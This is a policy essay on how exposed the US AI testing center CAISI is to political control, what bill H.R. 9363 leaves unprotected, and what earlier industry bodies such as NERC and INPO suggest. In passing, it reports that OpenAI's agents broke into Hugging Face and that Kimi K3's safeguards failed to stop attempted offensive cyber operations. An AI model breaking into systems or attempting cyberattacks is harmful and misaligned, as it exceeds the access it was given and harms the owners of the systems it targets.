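The layoffs that threatened the institute in February 2025 turned out smaller than NIST's employees had feared. At the time, Axios could not tell whether the administration was targeting the institute for its work or because new staff are the easiest to fire. Axios (2025) reported that NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees on March 3. None were technical staff, and 42 worked in the offices that run the CHIPS Act's semiconductor programs. One dismissed employee said two-thirds of the CHIPS for America staff had lost their jobs, according to Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025).

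Those programs had a statute and billions of dollars, and neither protected the people who ran them. H.R. 9363 would not have protected CAISI's staff either. Its special hiring authority might make some experts easier to dismiss, because staff hired outside the ordinary civil service usually wait two years before they can appeal a dismissal, about as long as one of Kratsios's "tours of duty" would last.

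In April 2026 CAISI lost its new director, the former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, within days. The Commerce Department, which had picked him, then chose Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports the department's explanation that it changed its mind while Burns was still completing his onboarding. Transformer reports that the White House stepped in to remove him four days into the job, partly out of antipathy toward Anthropic, which the Pentagon had already declared a supply-chain risk.

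On either account, H.R. 9363 would have allowed the dismissal. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the director, who must have suitable experience but would have no fixed term. The bill contains no provision on removal.

In June, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report of June 9. The pause came amid growing concern that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected that open findings help the whole research community and asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible" (Budd, 2026).

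CAISI has still published some assessments during the pause. In July, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute published a joint assessment of Kimi K3. They found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. CAISI's website also lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, which came out a week after the Journal's report. Both models are Chinese, so the order seems to have mainly affected reports on American ones. The assessments of Chinese models have also become narrower. In a letter, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China complains that the latest ones leave out propaganda and censorship, which Trump's own AI Action Plan required CAISI to study (Khanna, 2026).

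H.R. 9363 would help a little here. Under the bill, the director "may" publish any evaluation "as the Director determines appropriate". A director who wanted to publish could point to that clause, and officials who disagreed would have to persuade the director or find a new one, though finding a new one would be easy.

Fall resigned on July 20, after about three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment was always meant to be temporary and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, who had been in his own job for only three weeks, took over as acting director. Khanna's letter cites reports that the White House forced Fall out, but public information doesn't establish whether it did.

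A statute can set a deadline for replacing a director who resigns. H.R. 9363 gives the Secretary three months to appoint the first director but sets no deadline for filling later vacancies. A three-month limit on every vacancy would have expired on October 20, and in November the center still had only an acting director.

In August five Democrats in the U.S. Senate (2026) asked which officials decide whether a model is too risky, what part CAISI plays, and how a company can contest a decision. Ten days later Khanna asked Lutnick to justify the two directors' departures, the publication order and the deletion of the web page on testing agreements. All six belong to the minority party, which cannot issue subpoenas on its own, so the administration could ignore their questions. H.R. 9363 requires a yearly report, but the Secretary would not have to explain a dismissal or a withheld evaluation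 in it.

On November 8, ABC News reported that the center's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story relies on two anonymous former officials, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the center. H.R. 9363 would fix the center's place inside NIST, but the center could stay there and still report informally to the White House.

Transformer argues that writing CAISI into law would help protect it from political influence and keep a hostile administration from abolishing it. The second claim is right. But H.R. 9363 would not have prevented any of these events, and would have made only the publication order harder to carry out.

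### The case for being close to the president

Supporters of the new arrangement argue that working closer to Trump could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money, ABC News reported. CAISI had little influence on the June decisions about Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and a director who talks to the president's staff every week would be harder to overlook. In Britain, Jade Leung advised the prime minister on AI while serving as chief technology officer of the British institute, Transformer noted.

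The argument about money is weaker. The administration requested an increase to $27 million months before the reported change, and Congress decides whether to provide it.

The argument about influence is sound, but the institute can be heard by the White House without taking orders from it. H.R. 9363 provides a fairly safe way to do this by giving the director a seat in White House talks on AI policy. A formal seat leaves a much fuller record of meetings and papers than an informal reporting line does. With an informal line, staff who learn every day which findings would be unwelcome may also soften them before anyone gives an order.

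Under the bill, though, the director could send assessments directly to the National Security Council, while Congress would hear from the Secretary once a year. A sponsor could correct this imbalance by requiring the director to send the same assessments to the relevant committees, in classified form where necessary.

### How far Congress can protect the director

The Supreme Court has made it much harder to give a director the most obvious protection, a rule that the president or the Secretary can remove the director only *for cause*, such as neglect of duty or misconduct. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on June 29, 2026, the Court struck down such a protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission by six votes to three and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent behind many independent agencies. It held that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a congressional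 mandate against private parties. Officials who head such an agency must generally answer to the president, who can dismiss them at will.

CAISI's director would have a better claim to protection from removal than a Federal Trade Commissioner. The center would have no power to regulate anyone, and the director, appointed by the Secretary, would be at most an "inferior officer", an official supervised by someone below the president. The Court has twice upheld limits on removing certain inferior officers. *Slaughter* did not decide whether those rulings survive, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) warns that the decision's reasoning may have called them into question.

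Each compulsory power Congress added would weaken the director's claim to protection from dismissal, because a director who can demand a model, license an auditor or stop a release is enforcing the law against private companies. Congress may therefore have to choose between an institute that can compel developers and one whose director the president cannot easily dismiss. The Court did let Federal Reserve governors keep their protection, in a decision issued the same day, but it relied on that institution's "distinct historical tradition", which an institute founded in 2023 lacks.

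One way to avoid the choice is to divide the work. An advisory institute could test models and report the results, with some protection for its director, while the Commerce Department held the power to act on them. The department could still ignore the reports, but it would find it harder to suppress them.

Congress could also put the testers in its own branch of government. *Slaughter* accepts that Congress may set up independent agencies to help with its own functions. The head of the Government Accountability Office, for instance, serves for 15 years, and only Congress can remove him. A testing office on that model would be largely independent of the White House, but it could not enforce anything, and it might struggle to get classified help from the intelligence agencies. It would also depend on the goodwill of Congress, which closed its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 by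 cutting off its funding.

### Clauses that would have helped

| Subject | H.R. 9363 as introduced | A stronger clause |
|---|---|---|
| Director | The Secretary appoints one, with no fixed term | A five-year term, removal only for cause, and three months to fill any vacancy |
| Evaluations | The director may publish them | The director must publish a summary within 60 days, without dangerous details |
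| Company information | The center needs the company's consent to publish it | The company can protect trade secrets but cannot veto the result |
| Reports to Congress | The Secretary reports once a year | The director also reports directly, including on any order to withhold or change a finding |
| Money | Authorizes $20 million a year | Each spending act reserves a minimum sum |

A fixed term without protection from removal is mostly a signal that the office is meant to be independent. The commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics has a four-year term, but Trump fired Erika McEntarfer in August 2025, less than two years into hers, hours after a weak jobs report. The bureau kept publishing jobs reports under an acting head. For an institute that mainly produces information, a firm habit of publishing may matter more than who runs it.

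A duty to publish would have made the biggest difference in 2026, because officials could not have followed the June order without breaking the law. A judge could also have enforced it. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court said that courts can compel an agency to take a specific action the law requires, but not to do its general job better. To be enforceable, the duty would therefore have to be specific, such as "publish a summary within 60 days" rather than "promote transparency."

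The administration's reason for secrecy has some merit, since a detailed report on how a model helped design a pathogen could itself be dangerous. The Kimi K3 assessment suggests a reasonable compromise, because it disclosed that the safeguards had failed without giving instructions for causing harm. Even if officials classified a whole report to avoid embarrassment, a statute could require the center to send it to the congressional intelligence committees.

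Rules about procedure are also safer in court than limits on removal. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned the legitimacy of general procedural rules for how agencies use their powers. Congress could, for example, require written reasons and 30 days' notice before anyone dismisses the director. But such rules don't always prevent improper dismissals. A similar law covers inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal departments, yet Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them without notice in January 2025. A judge later found that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them.

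An institute that has to test a model within 30 days is better off with one director than with a board of members from both parties. If Congress forbade the board to act without a minimum number of members, a president could stop the institute from acting by removing enough of them, as happened at the National Labor Relations Board in 2025.

Protected funds would have mattered least in this period because nobody cut CAISI's appropriation. They would matter if an administration lost interest and NIST moved the money to other research.

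### Dependence on the companies

These clauses would make it harder for the White House to silence the institute, but CAISI would still need the companies' goodwill, as The Next Web's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* points out. A tester who writes a harsh report on one model may worry about losing early access to the next. Critics quoted by ABC News fear that CAISI could alter or mute its findings in deference to the industry. There is no public evidence that it has, but its evaluations of American models are unpublished, so outsiders have little to check.

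A dispute in June shows how secrecy can favor a company. While CAISI was under orders not to publish, Anthropic announced that the center's researchers had tested its old and new safeguards "and agree that they are extraordinarily strong", according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. That summary may well be fair, but the public heard it from the company that made the product and could not see how the researchers had tested the safeguards or what reservations they had.

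H.R. 9363 would make this imbalance permanent, because a company could quote the parts of an evaluation it liked and refuse consent to publish the information behind the rest. A sponsor could fix this by adding one sentence stating that a company that publicly cites an evaluation consents to the release of the full result, apart from trade secrets and dangerous details.

The bill also favors AI developers when the institute writes guidance. The director would have to consult them before publishing any standard, but would not have to consult their customers, independent researchers or anyone else outside government. Adding those groups to the requirement would cost almost nothing.

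The tools an institute uses can also create conflicts of interest. CAISI's partner on its new chemistry benchmark is Scale AI, and in 2025 Meta, which develops its own models, agreed to buy 49 percent of Scale. This doesn't mean that the benchmark favors Meta, and government scientists can check the questions. But an institute that uses outside tests or donated computing should disclose who owns the supplier and keep some test questions that no company has seen.

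### Staff who come from the laboratories

Few people outside the AI laboratories know how to test the most capable models, so the institute recruits people who have worked for the companies it examines. Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, once led work on model alignment at OpenAI. Staff also leave the institute for AI companies. Meyer reported that Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, announced her departure in February 2025, and she later joined Anthropic. Such moves spread expertise, but they also give officials a reason not to offend companies that might later hire them.

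Federal ethics rules cover some of the conflicts of interest that arise when the institute hires from industry. New employees must generally stay out of matters involving a former employer for a year, and it is a crime for them to work on matters that affect their own finances. If five companies have testing agreements, an engineer who used to work at one can still test models from the other four. Shares are a harder problem, because an engineer who still owns Anthropic stock could gain from a bad report on OpenAI. The institute should make its testers sell their shares in every AI developer, or at least keep those who can't sell away from testing.

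A ban on hiring from the laboratories would go too far, because it would exclude most of the qualified applicants. Burns's removal also shows that a candidate's industry ties can be used against them politically. Published rules that treat former employees of every company alike would make it harder for an official to penalize a candidate for having worked at a particular one. H.R. 9363 has no such rules, although it calls for the Secretary to recommend ways to recruit temporary staff from outside government.

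Outside research groups, as well as companies, can capture an institute. In December 2023 the House science committee wrote to NIST about how it was carrying out its new AI duties and how outside research groups might influence it. The group at issue was the RAND Corporation, a think tank, according to DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body* (2023). RAND had advised on Biden's executive order and had ties to technology billionaires and to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about catastrophic risks from AI.

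RAND has expertise in national security, so NIST had good reason to consult it. The risk was that one organization could help write a policy and then do the research it called for, with few critics involved. An institute can reduce this risk by inviting competing proposals, publishing its reasons for choosing one, and paying a second group to check important results. This takes longer, and classified work may have only one suitable partner.

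### Separating evaluators from the companies that pay them

Private evaluators have a clear conflict of interest, because a developer chooses and pays the firm that judges its model. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors against minimum standards, collect fees from developers that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. The memo argues that *Slaughter* and *Loper Bright* will make federal agencies less independent and less expert, so Congress should have those agencies oversee private testers.

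Neutral assignment is the best part of the plan. Suppose one of five accredited auditors is lenient. A developer that chooses its own auditor can hire the lenient one every time. If the clearinghouse assigns auditors at random, the lenient one gets only about one audit in five, and being lenient no longer brings it extra business.

Good evidence suggests that this can work. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues describe a two-year experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, plants chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool, and had some of their readings rechecked. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants cut their pollution.

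But Gujarat already required those plants to have audits, whereas the clearinghouse would be voluntary. The developers with the most to hide could stay out or keep hiring their own auditors. Congress could fix this by combining the plan with the FRONTIER Act, so that very large developers would have to hire a licensed auditor and the clearinghouse would choose which one.

Pollution is also easier to measure than the danger of an AI model, and a second inspector can repeat the reading. AI auditors may disagree in good faith about which test to run. There may also be too few auditors for random assignment to do much to keep them independent. If only two firms can test whether a model helps people make biological weapons, each developer will soon know both firms well. Private firms would also lack the government's classified knowledge of threats, so CAISI would still have to do some of the testing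 itself.

The clearinghouse would only partly prevent political control. Officials could not silence a private auditor as easily as they silenced CAISI in June. But the head of the clearinghouse would probably exercise executive power by accrediting private firms, so the president could replace that person with someone willing to drop an unwelcome auditor. A drafter could make it harder to drop auditors by requiring a hearing and published reasons before any auditor lost its accreditation.

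## What happened when other industries gave voluntary bodies legal backing

Electric utilities, accountants, chipmakers and nuclear operators have each relied on a private body to do work their whole industry needed. In all four cases, the US government came to support that body with money, legal force or a regulator's backing. We know who paid afterwards and who could punish a company, but much less about whether the results improved.

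| Body | What prompted the change | Who pays | Who can punish a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) | The 2003 blackout | Electricity suppliers, through a compulsory levy | NERC and its federal regulator |
| Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) | Enron and other accounting scandals | Listed companies, through a compulsory fee | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) |
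| SEMATECH | Japanese competition in computer chips | At first Congress and the members, half each; later the members alone | Nobody |
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) | The Three Mile Island accident of 1979 | Members, through dues | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and insurers |

### Electricity: rules without fines

Utilities founded NERC in 1968, three years after a blackout across the Northeast. NERC wrote rules for running the power grid but could not fine utilities that ignored them.

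On August 14, 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into trees while the alarm system at the local utility, FirstEnergy, was down. About 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power, some of them for four days. Estimates of the cost in the United States range from $4 billion to $10 billion. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) identified seven violations of NERC's policies. For instance, FirstEnergy did not return its system to a safe state within 30 minutes of losing a major line, and it did not warn neighboring systems.

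Other rules were too vague to apply. Two regional coordinators had no agreed procedure for handling a problem near their shared border, but investigators could not identify the exact violation because NERC's policy on coordination was not specific enough. NERC knew about such gaps and was slow to close them. The utilities shared the blame, because they drafted the standards and voted on them. They also had no duty to fix the weaknesses that audits found.

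The companies NERC oversaw also funded it. They paid dues to ten regional councils, which covered NERC's budget of $13 million a year. The task force thought this made it hard for NERC to act forcefully, and recommended funding it through a surcharge on electricity transmission, supervised by regulators.

Some enforcement was possible without a new law. In the West, many contracts for wholesale power required both sides to follow reliability standards. In the Northeast, utilities that didn't meet the standards faced growing scrutiny from their peers and the public. The task force found that both methods had helped. In April 2004 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate transmission, added a third method. Its standard terms for using power lines already required "good utility practice", and it announced that this included following NERC's rules. But many companies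 on the grid were not fully under FERC's authority, so the task force still wanted Congress to act.

Congress gave electric reliability standards legal backing in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. The act had the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) certify a single organization to write the standards. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) was the only applicant, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the Implementation of Task Force Recommendations* (2006). NERC drafts each standard, and FERC approves it or sends it back. Under the U.S. Code, an approved standard is binding, and either body can enforce it. The act allowed fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. The first standards became mandatory in June 2007.

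FERC can also order NERC to write standards on a particular subject by a deadline. On July 16, FERC (2026) gave NERC until the end of December to write standards for "computational loads", such as large data centers, which can disturb the grid. NERC had told FERC that action was needed, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Directs NERC to Submit Rules Addressing Risks* (2026).

The levy has given NERC far more money than the dues did. According to WECC, the western regional body, suppliers pay according to how much electricity their customers use, and FERC reviews the budgets of NERC and its six regional bodies each year. NERC collected $78 million in 2022 and plans to collect $153 million by 2029, according to *Comments on 2027 Business Plan and Budget* (2026), a joint filing by the public-power associations APPA, LPPC and TAPS. The associations, whose members are required to pay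 the levy, complain that consumers bear the cost and want annual increases below 10 percent.

It is harder to establish whether the grid became more reliable. The American Public Power Association reported that a speaker at NERC's August 2025 board meeting credited the 2005 act with a dramatic improvement, but a NERC meeting is not a neutral source. North America has not had another blackout as large as the one in 2003, but such events are rare. If they happen once every 20 years on average, there is about a 37 percent chance of going 20 years without one even if the law changed nothing.

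At $153 million a year, the levy would pay for itself if NERC's work prevented one $4 billion blackout every 26 years. This estimate leaves out what the utilities spend on compliance, which is probably much more than the levy.

Legal backing also did not make NERC use its powers. In February 2011, a cold spell knocked out power plants in Texas and the Southwest. Federal investigators recommended better preparation for winter, but NERC issued only voluntary guidance. In February 2021, plants in Texas froze again, and more than 4.5 million people lost power during a storm that killed at least 246 by the state's count. NERC's first mandatory standard on cold weather took effect in 2023. Industry representatives still vote on NERC's drafts, much as they did before 2005.

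### Accounting: from contributions to a compulsory fee

FASB, a private board founded in 1973, writes the accounting rules for American companies. The SEC recognized its standards from the start, so listed companies had to follow them. Its weakness was its funding, which came partly from selling publications but also from contributions by accounting firms and companies subject to its rules.

Donors to such bodies could expect something in return. In 2001 Enron considered giving $500,000 to the foundation behind FASB's international counterpart. According to an email that Senate investigators later released, Enron's chief accounting officer wanted to know whether the money would give the company any access to the process.

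After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which makes every listed company pay an annual fee toward the budget of the accounting standard setter, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB). Under the U.S. Code, different classes of company may pay different amounts, and the SEC reviews the fee. The SEC's *Order Regarding Review of Financial Accounting Standards Board (“FASB”) Accounting Support Fee* (2025) describes the aim as "an independent, stable source of funding". Under Section 109 of the act, the money does not have to go through congressional appropriations, so a late spending bill does not interrupt it.

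A dispute over stock options allows a rough comparison of FASB before and after the fee. In 1993 FASB proposed that companies count the options they give employees as an expense, which would have lowered reported profits. Companies protested, the Senate condemned the idea by 88 votes to 9, and FASB settled for disclosure in a footnote. In 2004, with the fee in place, FASB tried again. The House voted 312 to 111 to block most of the rule, but the bill died in the Senate and FASB went ahead. The fee doesn't fully explain the different outcome, because the scandals had also made generous treatment of executives harder to defend.

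The fee did not protect FASB from congressional pressure. In March 2009, during the financial crisis, members of a House subcommittee demanded looser rules for valuing banks' troubled assets and threatened to legislate. FASB loosened the rules three weeks later.

A compulsory fee does not guarantee a generous budget either. Sarbanes–Oxley also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors and has a similar fee. The SEC cut the board's 2026 budget by 9.4 percent and its fee by 18.4 percent, according to CFO Dive, and some observers saw an attempt to limit its enforcement work. The official who approves an institute's levy can underfund it almost as easily as legislators can through appropriations.

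### Computer chips: public money without power

Fourteen American chipmakers founded SEMATECH in 1987 to improve how they made chips, at a time when Japanese rivals were taking their customers. Congress let the Defense Department match the members' contributions with up to $100 million a year, but SEMATECH had no authority over anyone.

Members paid 1 percent of their chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. This meant a firm with sales of $50 million paid 2 percent and one with $3 billion paid half a percent. Small firms complained, and some stayed out. About 220 of the 400 technical employees were on loan from members, and they worked at the Texas headquarters for six months to two and a half years. Lending staff is a much bigger commitment than joining one of the task groups in NIST's AI consortium.

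*High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996), the best-known evaluation, estimates how membership affected firms' research spending. It compares members with other American chip firms between 1970 and 1993, allowing for each firm's age and past spending. Membership seemed to lower research spending by about 1.4 percent of sales, or roughly $300 million a year based on the sampled members' 1991 sales of $20.7 billion.

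Irwin and Klenow interpret the fall in research spending as a saving rather than a failure. If 14 firms each test the same machine, 13 of the tests are partly wasted, whereas a consortium can test it once. They conclude that firms had enough private reason to cooperate on such work without a subsidy.

Flamm and Wang (2003), in *SEMATECH Revisited*, found errors in the earlier study, added more firms and extended the data to 1998. Their estimates still suggested that members spent somewhat less, but the estimates were so imprecise and changed so much with the method that little can be concluded from them. Flamm and Wang also reject the inference about subsidies, because cooperation can lower research spending even when the research benefits outsiders.

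The evidence on competitiveness is weaker still. American chipmakers recovered after SEMATECH began, but the dollar had fallen, a trade agreement had restrained Japanese competition, and demand had shifted from memory chips toward microprocessors, where American firms were strong. Irwin and Klenow could not tell whether membership raised productivity.

Federal funding ended by mutual agreement in fiscal 1996. The understanding since 1987 had reportedly been that a successful consortium would stop needing it after about ten years. The members then paid more than before, which Flamm and Wang consider the only certain sign that they valued the work.

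But SEMATECH mostly did work that its members could soon use. About 80 percent of its research money went to projects meant to produce usable results within one to three years, according to *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium*. For a time, its rules also required equipment makers to wait a year before selling non-members what they had developed with its help. AI developers might likewise pay for shared tools that make testing cheaper, but work that mainly protects the public would still face the free-rider problem.

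### Nuclear power: private inspectors with a regulator behind them

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the strongest case for self-regulation. After the reactor accident at Three Mile Island, a panel appointed by President Carter recommended an industry body to improve safety, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Nuclear utilities founded INPO within months. Its teams, which include staff on loan from other utilities, inspect every plant and give it a confidential rating.

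Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, though no law requires it. This is partly because the Price–Anderson Act makes reactor owners share the cost of a major accident at anyone's plant. Each owner could now be billed more than $150 million per reactor. Devanney, a blogger who is scathing about the federal regulator, argues that this rule made the plants one another's insurers, and that a plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to get insurance.

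INPO's influence also depended on the regulator. INPO warned Philadelphia Electric for years about its Peach Bottom plant, with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote bluntly to the company's directors. The shutdown order had given them a reason to listen, and the company's two top executives soon left.

Nuclear plants have become much more reliable. According to slides by Ellis, a former head of INPO, a typical reactor could deliver 63 percent of its potential output in the early years and about 92 percent by 2014, while emergency shutdowns fell from seven a year to none. INPO can't take all the credit, because the NRC tightened its own rules after 1979 and competition later gave owners a strong reason to keep their plants running. Ellis calls self-regulation "not perfect and not sufficient".

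The arrangement is now under strain. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that nuclear startups have been slow to join INPO. Of the nine companies in a federal program for new reactors, only one had joined INPO's program for suppliers by April. An adviser to one of the others said it was too early to commit. Meanwhile, the NRC plans fewer inspections at power plants, partly because it trusts the industry's safety culture. That trust is based on the record of INPO's existing members, to which the startups have not contributed.

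### What the cases have in common

Three of the four changes followed a disaster or scandal, and the fourth followed a collapse in market share. The disasters mattered mostly because they made lawmakers willing to vote for change. For example, bills to make NERC's standards binding were already before Congress when the blackout inquiry reported, and many people at NERC and in the industry supported them. A sponsor of an AI bill can likewise have a well-drafted text ready before an accident makes Congress willing to pass it.

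Congress kept all of these bodies outside government. Engineers and accountants went on drafting the rules, while an older agency approved or enforced them. This kept the expertise but also left the industry with a good deal of influence, as the delay over winter rules shows. CAISI, by contrast, is already a government body. NIST's AI consortium is closer to what NERC was before 2005.

The money also became harder to withhold. Companies cannot refuse NERC's levy or FASB's fee. A nuclear utility could legally stop paying INPO, but it would have to explain why to its insurer. Even SEMATECH required two years' notice before a member left, which gave it time to adjust its budget. CAISI could ask for similar notice in its testing agreements without a new law.

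### Schemes that do not fit

Famous cases are a biased sample, because people write about institutions that lasted and voluntary schemes that failed badly enough to change the law. Voluntary schemes attract little attention when they quietly work or quietly achieve nothing.

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team is a voluntary scheme that appears to have worked. The federal aviation regulator, airlines, manufacturers and unions formed it in the late 1990s to study accident data and agree on fixes. By its own estimate, the risk of dying on an American commercial flight fell by 83 percent in ten years. No statute created the team, but the regulator was a member and could have imposed many of the same measures. SEMATECH worked after 1996 without a public subsidy or a regulator, but its members paid for it to improve their manufacturing, not to protect the public.

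After the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, American chemical companies adopted a self-regulation program called Responsible Care. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (Andrew King and Michael Lenox, 2000) found that members reduced their pollution more slowly than comparable firms outside the program. The program had no outside inspections at the time and did not expel members for poor performance, so a company could join for its reputation and change very little.

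Statutory bodies fail too. In 2001 NRC staff suspected dangerous cracks at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio and drafted an order to shut it down for inspection by the end of the year. The agency let the owner, a subsidiary of FirstEnergy, keep running it until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had agreed to the delay largely to save the company money. INPO had also missed the corrosion.

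The accounting inspectors failed in a different way. Between 2015 and 2017, current and former staff of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board leaked secret lists of planned inspections to KPMG, one of the firms the board inspects. Some of them had moved to KPMG or hoped to. KPMG used the lists to revise its paperwork, and in 2019 it paid $50 million to settle the case. An AI developer that learned a test's questions in advance could similarly prepare its model for them.

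Together, these cases support having a regulator with enforcement powers behind the expert body more than they support giving that body its own statute. INPO and the aviation team did well without a statute, but both worked in industries where a regulator could close a plant or ground a plane.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

FERC, the SEC and the NRC, or their predecessors, were overseeing their industries long before Congress or a crisis strengthened the private bodies. AI has no such regulator, so a law that made an AI consortium's standards binding would also have to decide who approves them and who hears appeals.

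There are also far fewer companies, and the leading ones compete directly. INPO had 26 members when Ellis gave his talk. In its early years, most members had local monopolies, so they could share embarrassing information without losing customers. If one AI developer criticized another's safeguards, customers might reasonably suspect a sales tactic, so a peer-review system would probably need government staff to lead the visits.

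An accident at one nuclear plant can hurt the owners of every other plant, because it can turn the public against nuclear power and because the Price–Anderson Act makes them share the cost of damage beyond the plant's own insurance. AI companies are less exposed to one another's accidents. Support for stricter rules on all of them grew after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but a rival could also hope to win OpenAI's customers. Congress could increase their exposure by making large developers share the cost of one another's worst accidents.

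Measurement is less mature in AI than in nuclear power or electricity. An inspector can count a reactor's emergency shutdowns, and a grid operator knows whether the system returned to its limits within 30 minutes. Nobody yet knows how well a model's test scores predict the harm it will do after release. NERC's rule on coordination was too vague to enforce even in hindsight, and fines would not have made it clearer. A statute that made today's AI tests compulsory could have the same problem, which is a reason to begin with duties that are easy to verify, such as reporting incidents and giving testers access.

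AI also changes faster. Almost four years passed between the 2003 blackout and the first mandatory standards. At the pace the UK institute measured, the cyber tasks that models can complete would become nearly 600 times longer in that time. The FERC order on data centers is more encouraging because, with the law already in place, the regulator could demand new standards in under six months, though it still has to review what NERC sends.

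Finally, a power line or a reactor can't move abroad. The grid crosses the Canadian border, so Canadian provinces had a practical reason to adopt compatible rules, and by June 2006 NERC's standards were mandatory in Ontario, Alberta and New Brunswick. AI developers in other countries have no such reason to follow American rules. A levy on American developers would not apply to a laboratory in Beijing that gives its model away, and if the rules made American models later or more expensive, some customers would use the Chinese model instead.
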